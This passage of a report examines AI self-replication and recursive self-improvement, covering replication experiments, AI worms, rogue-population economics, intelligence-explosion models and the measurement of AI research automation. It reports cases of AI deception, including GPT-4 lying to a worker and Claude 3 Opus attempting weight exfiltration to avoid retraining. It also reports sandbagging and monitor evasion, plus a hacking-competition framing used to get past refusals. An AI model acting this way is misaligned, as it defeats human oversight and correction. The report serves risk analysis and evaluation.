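If 3% of the copies are removed each day, the population grows by 2% a day, and 1,000 copies become about 7,200 after 100 days. If each copy earns $25 instead of $50, perhaps because the copies compete for the same freelance jobs, the population adds only 2.5% a day while still losing 3%. It then falls from 1,000 to about 600 after 100 days.

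Copies can withstand a higher removal rate if they pool their savings. If each copy saves alone and its savings are lost when it is removed, it must survive for 20 days before it can reproduce. With 3% removed each day, about 54 of 100 copies last that long and each starts one more, for a total of about 109. At 4%, only 44 survive and the total falls to 88. The break-even rate is about 3.4% a day when copies save alone, compared with 5% when they pool. But a shared pool also gives the authorities a single fund to trace and freeze.

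Clearing $50 a day is also harder than it looks, because a copy has to pay for its processors. Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100, a data-centre processor that can run a small capable model, at $1 to $2 an hour. A copy that ran all day would have to bring in $74 to $98 to have $50 left. The 122-billion-parameter model used two larger processors, which cost $5 to $8 an hour for the pair, so a copy using them would have to bring in $170 to $242.

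### The first tests

According to OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4, evaluators at ARC Evals (now METR) connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. They then examined whether this system, starting with a little money and a cloud server, could earn more money, set up copies and make itself harder to stop, and found that it could not. In the episode that drew the most attention, the model told a freelance worker that it had a vision impairment, to explain why it needed help with a test meant to keep out bots. The lie worked, but it completed only a small part of one stage of the overall task.

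RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, broke replication into 20 families of tasks that cover obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, deploying a copy and persisting. According to Air and colleagues, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. It did so on 9 when the institute used only the hardest variants. Models could rent cloud servers and extract weights from behind simple security. They struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably, so persistence was among the weakest stages.

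Those scores use a generous measure, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 7% of single attempts would score just over 50%. The measure is reasonable for an agent that can retry unnoticed, but it is a poor guide to tasks where the first failure raises an alarm. RepliBench also scored each task separately, so no model had to carry the results of one stage into the next.

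Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI agents could carry out the whole replication process. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, had made working copies of themselves. The paper said the systems could use this ability to avoid shutdown and create chains of replicas, and warned that AI systems might eventually "form an AI species" and collude against people. A follow-up by the group, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), argued that earlier evaluations had missed the danger because they tested only subtasks.

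The Fudan group was right that a model can complete every subtask and still fail to combine them, but its tests left out the harder stages. Air and colleagues point out that the agents already had access to the machine they copied themselves to. They did not have to break into a server or rent one, and as open-weight models they had no developer's defences to get past. The remaining work was mostly installation, which falls far short of establishing an uncontrolled population.

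Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", because the Fudan results suggested that models have the ability and RepliBench suggested that they don't. They found no study in which a system had sustained itself through a realistic series of obstacles. The studies disagree less than the grade suggests, because they tested different parts of the problem, and a model that can copy itself to an open machine may still be unable to pass an identity check.

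### Breaking in and copying

Experiments in 2026 added the break-in that earlier ones lacked. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told agents to attack a server running a deliberately vulnerable web application, then install a working copy of a model there. The agents were given the server's address but had to find the vulnerability themselves.

Excluding runs in which a model refused, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B produced a working replica in 33% of attempts, and the larger but older Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did so in 19%. The older model gained full control of the server in 64% of runs, so most of its failures came afterwards. About half the time, it failed to hand over to the second agent that was supposed to do the copying.

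Closed models improved quickly on the same task. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs. However, these models were copying Qwen's weights, which the researchers had placed on the starting machine. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can break in and install a model, but does not measure whether it could obtain its own weights.

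Refusals greatly lower the success rates. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it completed the task in only 15% of all runs. For an attacker with an open-weight model, the relevant rates are the higher ones that exclude refusals, because the attacker can often avoid refusals. Air and colleagues often got past Qwen's by describing the task as a hacking competition, and anyone can remove them from an open-weight model with further training.

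To keep spreading, replicas must also copy themselves. Replicas of the older Qwen model installed another copy in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third. At a 6% success rate, a copy that could make 20 attempts would leave 1.2 successors on average, enough for slow growth. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single prompt.

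The targets were easy to break into because each had one simple flaw, no intrusion detection, and login details stored where a real application would rarely keep them. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding vulnerable servers with suitable processors, which they did not test.

The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) got around part of that bottleneck by running its model only on machines with a suitable processor. Copies on weaker machines, such as internet-connected devices, sent their queries to the machines running the model. In 15 trials of seven days each, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines on a 33-machine network, and its longest chain of copies ran to seven generations. It worked out a new attack for each machine, whereas an ordinary worm relies on a fixed set of flaws and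 stops spreading once defenders have patched them. By reading published warnings, it also exploited three flaws that were disclosed after its model's training data ended.

Four months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that models were too large for attackers to carry inside malware. That judgement is now out of date, at least for networks with some powerful machines. But Guan and colleagues had filled their network with known weaknesses, and they chose not to make the worm stealthy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the result as stronger evidence of such a worm's ability to adapt than of its ability to hide. It adds that defenders can still stop the spread by dividing up networks, isolating infected machines, revoking stolen credentials and patching software.

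Copies that run on stolen computing power don't have to earn money. Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each new infection at zero, since the victims supply the computing power. The copies' growth then depends on how fast they find new machines and how fast defenders clean up the old ones. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If detection always led to removal, and half the copies lasted 10 days, defenders would remove about 7% of them a day. That would shrink the paying population described above, but not one that doubled every five days, which adds about 15% a day.

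### Small models on household devices

In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers argued that small models may be months away from being able to spread across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes, with the population doubling over a period of days (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*).

They first tested whether models could run on such hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself working on eight of nine types of device. Nolan reports that the researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. That model produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or about 34,000 a day. An agent that needed 100,000 tokens to take over its next device would take about three days to do so, so a population of such agents would grow slowly even if nobody tried to stop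 it.

The second test used eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole copying cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. They did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones, and their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Zhou and Freeman extrapolated from past progress to estimate that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

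Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating-system project Rocky Linux, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The target machines required no login, and the researchers had told the programs to spread. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Zhou and Freeman had already acknowledged that their result was an upper bound because the machines were open, and that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it.

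That last limitation seems the most serious. The warning was about a replicator that could not be shut off, but one that depends on a single outside server can be stopped by shutting down that server. The missing login matters less, since Guan and colleagues had already shown a small model breaking into devices. But nobody has yet shown a small model completing every step on cheap hardware, and the forecast depends on progress on separate steps carrying over to the full sequence.

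### Copying without instructions

In all these experiments, people told the systems to copy themselves. The experiments are good evidence about what a criminal could do with an open-weight model, but much weaker evidence that a model would try to escape on its own.

Air and colleagues summarise other researchers' findings on whether models try to copy themselves. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after its developers had trained it on documents describing plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. In another study, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they controlled a cluster of servers. This second result shows that copying can happen as a side effect of assigned work. It does not show that the models wanted to escape, because an agent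 whose job is to keep a service running may have an ordinary reason to start another copy.

The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts to self-replicate in its evaluations, even though success rates on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

### How much a rogue population would matter

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) found no decisive barrier to rogue AI systems growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. METR reasoned that they could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year by capturing 5% of the market for business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into making payments. METR also thought that competent agents could hide most of their computing power from the authorities.

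That income would support the lower end of METR's range more easily than the upper end. At $1 to $2 an hour, $300 million rents between about 17,000 and 34,000 A100 processors for a year. One processor can serve several agents at once, but millions of capable agents would probably still need much more money or a great deal of stolen hardware. In a discussion of the *ai 2027 rogue replication timeline*, a scenario about escaped AI systems, one contributor wrote that they had at first expected larger effects but came to think that models with roughly human ability at many tasks are too large for the rogue population to exceed a few million.

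A few million AI copies committing fraud around the clock would be a serious problem, but whether they would be a catastrophe depends on what else they can do. OpenAI's decision not to track replication seems to rest on similar reasoning. Ten thousand copies that translate documents to pay for their servers would be a nuisance. A worm does harm just by spreading, though the ability that makes it dangerous is hacking. Guan and colleagues note that NotPetya, an ordinary worm, caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017, which is ten times the threshold in California's law but far below the hundreds of billions that OpenAI counts as severe.

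The best argument that replication adds a danger of its own is that copies outside a developer's reach could replace their own model with a better one when somebody publishes it. A population of copies that is harmless today might therefore become dangerous later without anyone deciding to make it so.

Criminals can run an open-weight model themselves, so rogue copies might add little to the danger that publishing it had already created. This argument doesn't apply to a closed frontier model that escapes, because nobody outside the developer would otherwise have it. But such a model would also have the most difficulty escaping and the fewest places where it could run.

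## How AI self-improvement would work and what could limit it

A model that can do AI research could help build a better model, which could then help build its own successor. If this recursive self-improvement compressed years of progress into months, the result would be an intelligence explosion. Escaped copies of a model that can't do AI research would have to wait for someone to publish a better one.

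### From Good's argument to an AI workforce

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast the idea as the question of how much growth comes from reinvesting cognitive work.

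Self-improvement is not certain to cause an intelligence explosion. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so a better designer may still make slower progress than its predecessor. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that an explosion might not follow even if AI could do all AI research as well as people and at the same cost.

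Modern models therefore replace Good's single machine with a research workforce. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published an influential version with the research organisation Forethought in 2025. They asked what would happen if AI did all the research while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. The loop has three steps:

1. AI systems do research tasks, such as proposing a change to a training method, writing the code and running the experiment.
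2. The research yields better algorithms, so the same chips can train a more capable model or run more copies of the existing one.
3. The better or more numerous systems go back to work on the next improvement.

Suppose a developer has enough chips to run 1,000 AI systems that do AI research, and these systems find a way to halve the computing power each of them needs. The developer can now run 2,000 on the same chips. Progress speeds up if the 2,000 find the next halving sooner than the 1,000 found the last one, and slows down if the next halving takes more than twice as much work to find.

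*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. At about 500,000 tokens per researcher per working day, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. AI could also help design better chips, but manufacturing them takes years, so most of this work focuses on software.

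### When the loop speeds up

In the simplest mathematical version, S = R^r, where R is all the research done so far, S is the level of the software, and r is the one important parameter. Each doubling of R then doubles S r times. If AI does all the research, the research workforce grows in proportion to S.

To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last but 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, slows when r is below 1, and keeps a steady pace when r is exactly 1.

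Small differences in r greatly change how long improvement takes. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take 28 months at r = 1.2, 45 months at r = 1 and 20 years at r = 0.7.

Chan and colleagues calculate a faster acceleration, with progress reaching ten times today's pace after about a year and a half, compared with about three years in the simple model with r = 1.2. Part of the difference is that their r is higher, at about 1.39. They also use an estimate in which doubling the research workforce multiplies the pace of discovery by about 2.6. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the more usual assumption that doubling the workforce less than doubles the pace, because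 researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If doubling the workforce only doubled the pace and nothing else in the estimate changed, r would fall to 0.99 and the acceleration would disappear. This correction is not quite fair, because the original estimate fitted both quantities to the same data. Still, the forecast deserves some suspicion because it relies on an unusually large benefit from adding researchers.

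### What history suggests about r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For example, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the growth in AI efficiency at about 2.5-fold a year and the growth in research staff at about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two rates, on a logarithmic scale, is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates:

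| Source | What it measured | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
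| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses the chess estimate, the lowest, and still treats runaway software progress as plausible enough to prepare for.

Problems with the data could make estimates of r too high or too low. Developers were adding chips quickly during this period, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from computing power, which would make r look too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r look too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, a method that captures little of the work companies keep secret. It is also uncertain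 whether a relationship observed while research effort grew at ordinary rates would hold if the workforce grew a hundredfold in a year.

Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. The size of an explosion therefore depends on how much room is left for improvement. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives a probability of about 60% that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. In an online discussion of the paper, one author called the estimates of software's limits "especially speculative" and accepted a critic's point that a wider range would make very large explosions more likely.

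### More researchers or better ones

The simple model assumes that many weak researchers can replace a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

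An intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less compute, but progress is held up until people finish the rest. Improving capability alone lets AI take on more tasks, but the AI workforce does not grow because the same chips have to cover all of them.

Tadepalli calculated separate returns for capability and efficiency, both of which must exceed 1 for an explosion. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew the inputs at random from ranges meant to span the published evidence, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. He warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, and his model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. The speed of efficiency progress made the largest difference. Explosions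 occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Developers could therefore settle much of the question by publishing how quickly their efficiency improves.

The high figure for capability depends on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still requires people. If half the work requires people today, a fifth would require them after one doubling and about 8% after two. No public list shows how AI researchers spend their time, so he based the calculation on the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite. Automation will be slower than he calculates if much of the researchers' work consists of judgements that do not fit into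 tasks with a clear end.

### Experiments need chips

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. If the AI workforce doubled while the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have half as much computing power for experiments.

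In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show that whether AI research leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If it is a poor substitute, computing power caps research output, however many AI researchers there are. Software alone could then cause an explosion only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one too. The history of technology gives little support for that, because ideas have generally become harder to find. If thinking is a good substitute for experiments, an explosion is at least possible.

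The evidence does not settle which is the case. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this by themselves, because they would increase the effective size of experiments and of the largest runs by the same factor. But experiments may not have to grow that much, since researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might get better at it.

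A related problem is that many past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithmic quality. With 100 units of computing power, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but further improvement adds nothing until the developer buys more chips. They also give a reason to doubt this limit. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected more chips, and might have found different ones if they had expected a shortage.

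A shortage of data could also limit self-improvement. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can instead generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. AI research can often use the same method, since an agent can change a training program and see whether it runs faster. In biology, feedback may have to come from slow and expensive laboratory work.

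### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose AI does a share f of the research work s times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their old pace. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − f) + f/s, so the overall speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the job takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, a speed-up of about 9.2. An infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 10. A fivefold acceleration, the pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold, requires AI to do at least 80% of the work if it works instantly, and about 89% if it is ten times as fast as people. Coding might take 30% of a research team's time. If AI did all of it instantly, the team would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

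Extra work on automated tasks can sometimes reduce the need for the others, which the formula ignores. For example, a team that is bad at choosing which experiment to run could have AI run 50 of them, if it had enough chips. Tadepalli's model allows for this. If every task is needed in a fixed proportion, as the formula assumes, automating 80% of the tasks can speed up research at most fivefold. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well one kind of work can replace another, the limit is about 62-fold, although reaching it would take unlimited AI labour. Nobody has good data on which assumption is closer to the truth for AI research.

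The share of tasks that are automated also keeps rising. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could cause an explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The outcome then depends on whether AI takes over the remaining tasks faster than they slow down the rest of the research.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of AI development than with others, which could produce "growth spurts" that stall. AI is likely to be good at speeding up the low-level code that runs on chips, for example, because it can measure the result immediately. But if that code already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. A brief surge from easy gains might therefore be mistaken for the start of an intelligence explosion.

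### The time each round takes

The formula for r treats improvement as continuous, but real improvements come in rounds, and a large training run can take three months or more. To examine how this changes the result, Ord describes an older thought experiment in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so they would complete infinitely many doublings within four years. This is possible only because the time per round shrinks towards zero.

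Ord considers such a collapse very unlikely, because some part of the process will always take a minimum amount of time. He thinks a plausible explosion would begin as AI replaced human labour and each round became shorter. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, growth would settle into a fast but steady exponential. It would then level off at some ceiling, such as the best that the current type of algorithm can achieve, which might be well below the limits of intelligence.

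A minimum time per round rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but growth could still be fast. If each round took a month and doubled a system's capability, capability would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Developers may also be able to shorten the rounds, for example by improving an existing model each time instead of training a new one.

### Why speed is dangerous

Faster research would bring benefits such as medical cures sooner, but it is dangerous mainly because protections may not keep up with new abilities. Many protections depend on work that AI can't speed up as much. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

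Oversight also happens at a human pace. California normally requires risk summaries every three months. If AI progress were ten times faster, each interval would contain what would be two and a half years of progress at today's rate. The tests might then be out of date before anyone had read the results. Ord adds that bigger jumps between releases would give society fewer chances to learn from the harm done by moderately capable systems.

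Automation could also weaken control because, as people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and eventually lose the expertise to recognise them. If a misaligned system manipulated its successor's training, as Anthropic fears, and each successor did the same, one undetected failure could affect every later model. Slower progress would give people more time to detect the failure, but would not remove the danger.

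Faster AI progress would also widen any lead. If progress were ten times as fast, a competitor three months behind would trail by as much as two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive military advantage, and that rivals might attack first to prevent it.

The argument from speed assumes that AI would accelerate dangers more than protections. AI could also do safety research, monitor other systems and help governments respond. Whether this would be enough depends partly on how much of their AI workforce developers assign to this work, and a close race would pressure them to assign less. Overseers would also have to trust safety research done by systems that might themselves be misaligned.

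### The sceptical case

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists critics' objections to the idea of an explosion, which concern its growth assumptions, the bottlenecks, the feasibility of self-improvement and the way its proponents argue. The philosopher David Thorstad, for example, finds too little support for the premise that growth would accelerate. This is a fair criticism of Good, who offered no evidence for that premise. The modern models at least have explicit assumptions that have been compared with data, although the data are too weak to rule out either result.

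The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical more broadly, and call their view "AI as normal technology". They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to adopt a technology and learn to use it safely. Some evidence fits this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They also note that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

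However, slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not stop a loop that runs inside a few AI companies, which are quick to use their own models. It would limit the loop mainly by reducing the revenue that pays for chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the most likely near-term acceleration is narrow, in tasks such as programming and mathematics where a computer can check the answer. AI might then become far better than people at these tasks while most of the economy changed slowly. That would fit much of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but it offers limited reassurance about safety, because programming skill is also useful for hacking and AI research.

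Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated whether the loop can already sustain itself. They calculated that, for this to happen, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, and the engineers probably overestimated the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues therefore concluded that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself in September 2026 but appeared to be getting stronger.

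## Measuring self-improvement

Developers look for self-improvement in three ways. They test models on research tasks, estimate how much of their own research AI does, and track how fast each new model improves on the last. Developers can run the tests before releasing a model, but the tests cover only small pieces of research. The estimates cover real work, though they often rely on employees' impressions or other models' ratings. The pace of improvement is closest to what people worry about, but a speedup becomes visible late and can have causes other than AI.

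### Tests on research tasks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) covers five self-improvement tests. OpenAI introduced the set two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol, because models were close to the maximum score on one older test and some problems in another turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions.

The most realistic of the five tests uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. It includes six auditing tasks, in which the model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or a faulty training environment without being told what to look for. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early indicator of whether AI can speed up research, because bugs waste computing power and finding them mostly means searching through a lot of information.

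Astra succeeded on 32 of 41 bugs (78.05%), which was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. With so few bugs, each one is worth 2.4 points. If they were a random sample of research bugs, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 88%, so a model might land just above or below the threshold by chance.

The other four tests are more artificial:

- **KernelGen 1P:** The agent writes kernels, the low-level programs that do the calculations on a chip, for OpenAI's own hardware. They must be correct and faster than a baseline.
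- **NanoGPT:** The agent speeds up the training of a small language model on one processor.
- **PostTrainBench Lite:** The agent has five hours and one processor to improve an open-source model that has had only its initial training. There are 12 versions, which combine three models with four benchmarks.
- **MLE-Bench Revised:** The agent works on 72 problems from machine-learning competitions. OpenAI ranks its solutions against a reference set that it generated by spending extra computing power on the same problems.

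The NanoGPT score is the share of training time that the agent saves:

score = (baseline time − new time) / baseline time

Suppose the baseline takes 60 minutes. An agent that cuts this to 30 minutes scores 50%, one that cuts it to 15 scores 75%, and one that cuts it to 7.5 scores 87.5%. Each step doubles the speed, but the score rises by 50 points, then 25, then 12.5. Progress would therefore seem to slow even if every new model doubled the speed. The best human solution scores 72.38%, or about 16.6 minutes in this example.

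PostTrainBench Lite has a different problem in that it cannot measure how far an agent has surpassed the reference model. An agent scores 0 if it leaves the model no better than it was, and 1 if it matches or beats the reference, a version of the model that has been through full instruction training. If the untrained version gets 20 points on a benchmark and the reference gets 60, an agent that raises the model to 50 scores 0.75, and one that raises it to either 60 or 80 scores 1.

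OpenAI acknowledges that success on NanoGPT does not show that a model could design and run a frontier-scale training run. None of the five tests requires a model to choose a research direction and pursue it for months. The High threshold describes a model's effect on a whole research staff, which none of the tests measures directly, so OpenAI has to infer it from the scores and other evidence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High. GPT-6.2 Astra reached it four months later.

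A model might also score low on purpose. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on evaluations and evade monitoring, it could do so undetected. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it is not evidence that Astra held back on the research tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the outside tester METR, reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

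### How much of the work AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger, since Claude presumably also helps with work that people lead.

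Citing a securities filing, Infobae reported that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, worked out what an earlier figure of this kind implied for research. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In the simplest economic model, if code output rises M-fold, coding used to take a share β of researchers' time, and AI helps with nothing else, then research output rises by:

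U = M^β

Kwa assumed that coding took half of researchers' time, so eight times as much code means 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research output. The estimate stays between about 2.7 and 3.1 however well extra code can replace other research work. If it is a poor replacement, researchers will have shifted time from coding to other work, so coding must have become about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good replacement, they will have spent nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold speed-up would have been enough.

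This stability is a mathematical coincidence that holds only when M is near 7.4. For a moderate range of assumptions about replacement, Kwa's model gives 2.75 to 2.91 when M is 8. When M is 45, the same equations give 3.7 to 12, so the more striking figure is less informative. A jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter also suggests that Anthropic may not have counted the same thing both times.

Another weakness of counting lines of code is that AI may write more of them to do the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting the eightfold figure by the middle of that range leaves about 4.4 times as much code. If AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, research output rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that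 draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody would have written by hand. Kwa settled on about 2.5 times as a reasonable estimate.

Even that would not make AI progress 2.5 times as fast, because experiments also need chips. Kwa cites a formula in which the pace of research grows with labour raised to the power 0.55 and compute raised to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, 2.8 times the research output yields about 1.8 times the pace, and doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the output. Experts also disagree on this conversion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fourfold gain in labour would make progress 1.75 times as fast, while the formula Kwa cites gives 2.1 times.

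### Trials and surveys

A controlled trial would avoid most of these assumptions. In its 2025 trial, METR randomly decided which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The trial's tools are long out of date, and Kwa thinks inexperience with AI explains part of the result. But the trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

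METR could not run a similar trial later because developers so strongly preferred working with AI. Those who still agreed to work without it would probably be people who gained little from it, so a trial of them would understate the benefit. Such trials are the best way to measure how useful AI is, but they become harder to run as AI becomes more useful. In a METR survey, engineers and researchers estimated that AI made them about twice as fast.

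Surveys inside a company are easier to run, but METR (2026) found little value in the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, but thought that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR relied instead on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI could do all of it.

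### The pace of progress at Anthropic

If AI is making research faster, models should improve faster too. A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether this was happening. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team reviewed results for unreleased models, data on computing power and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

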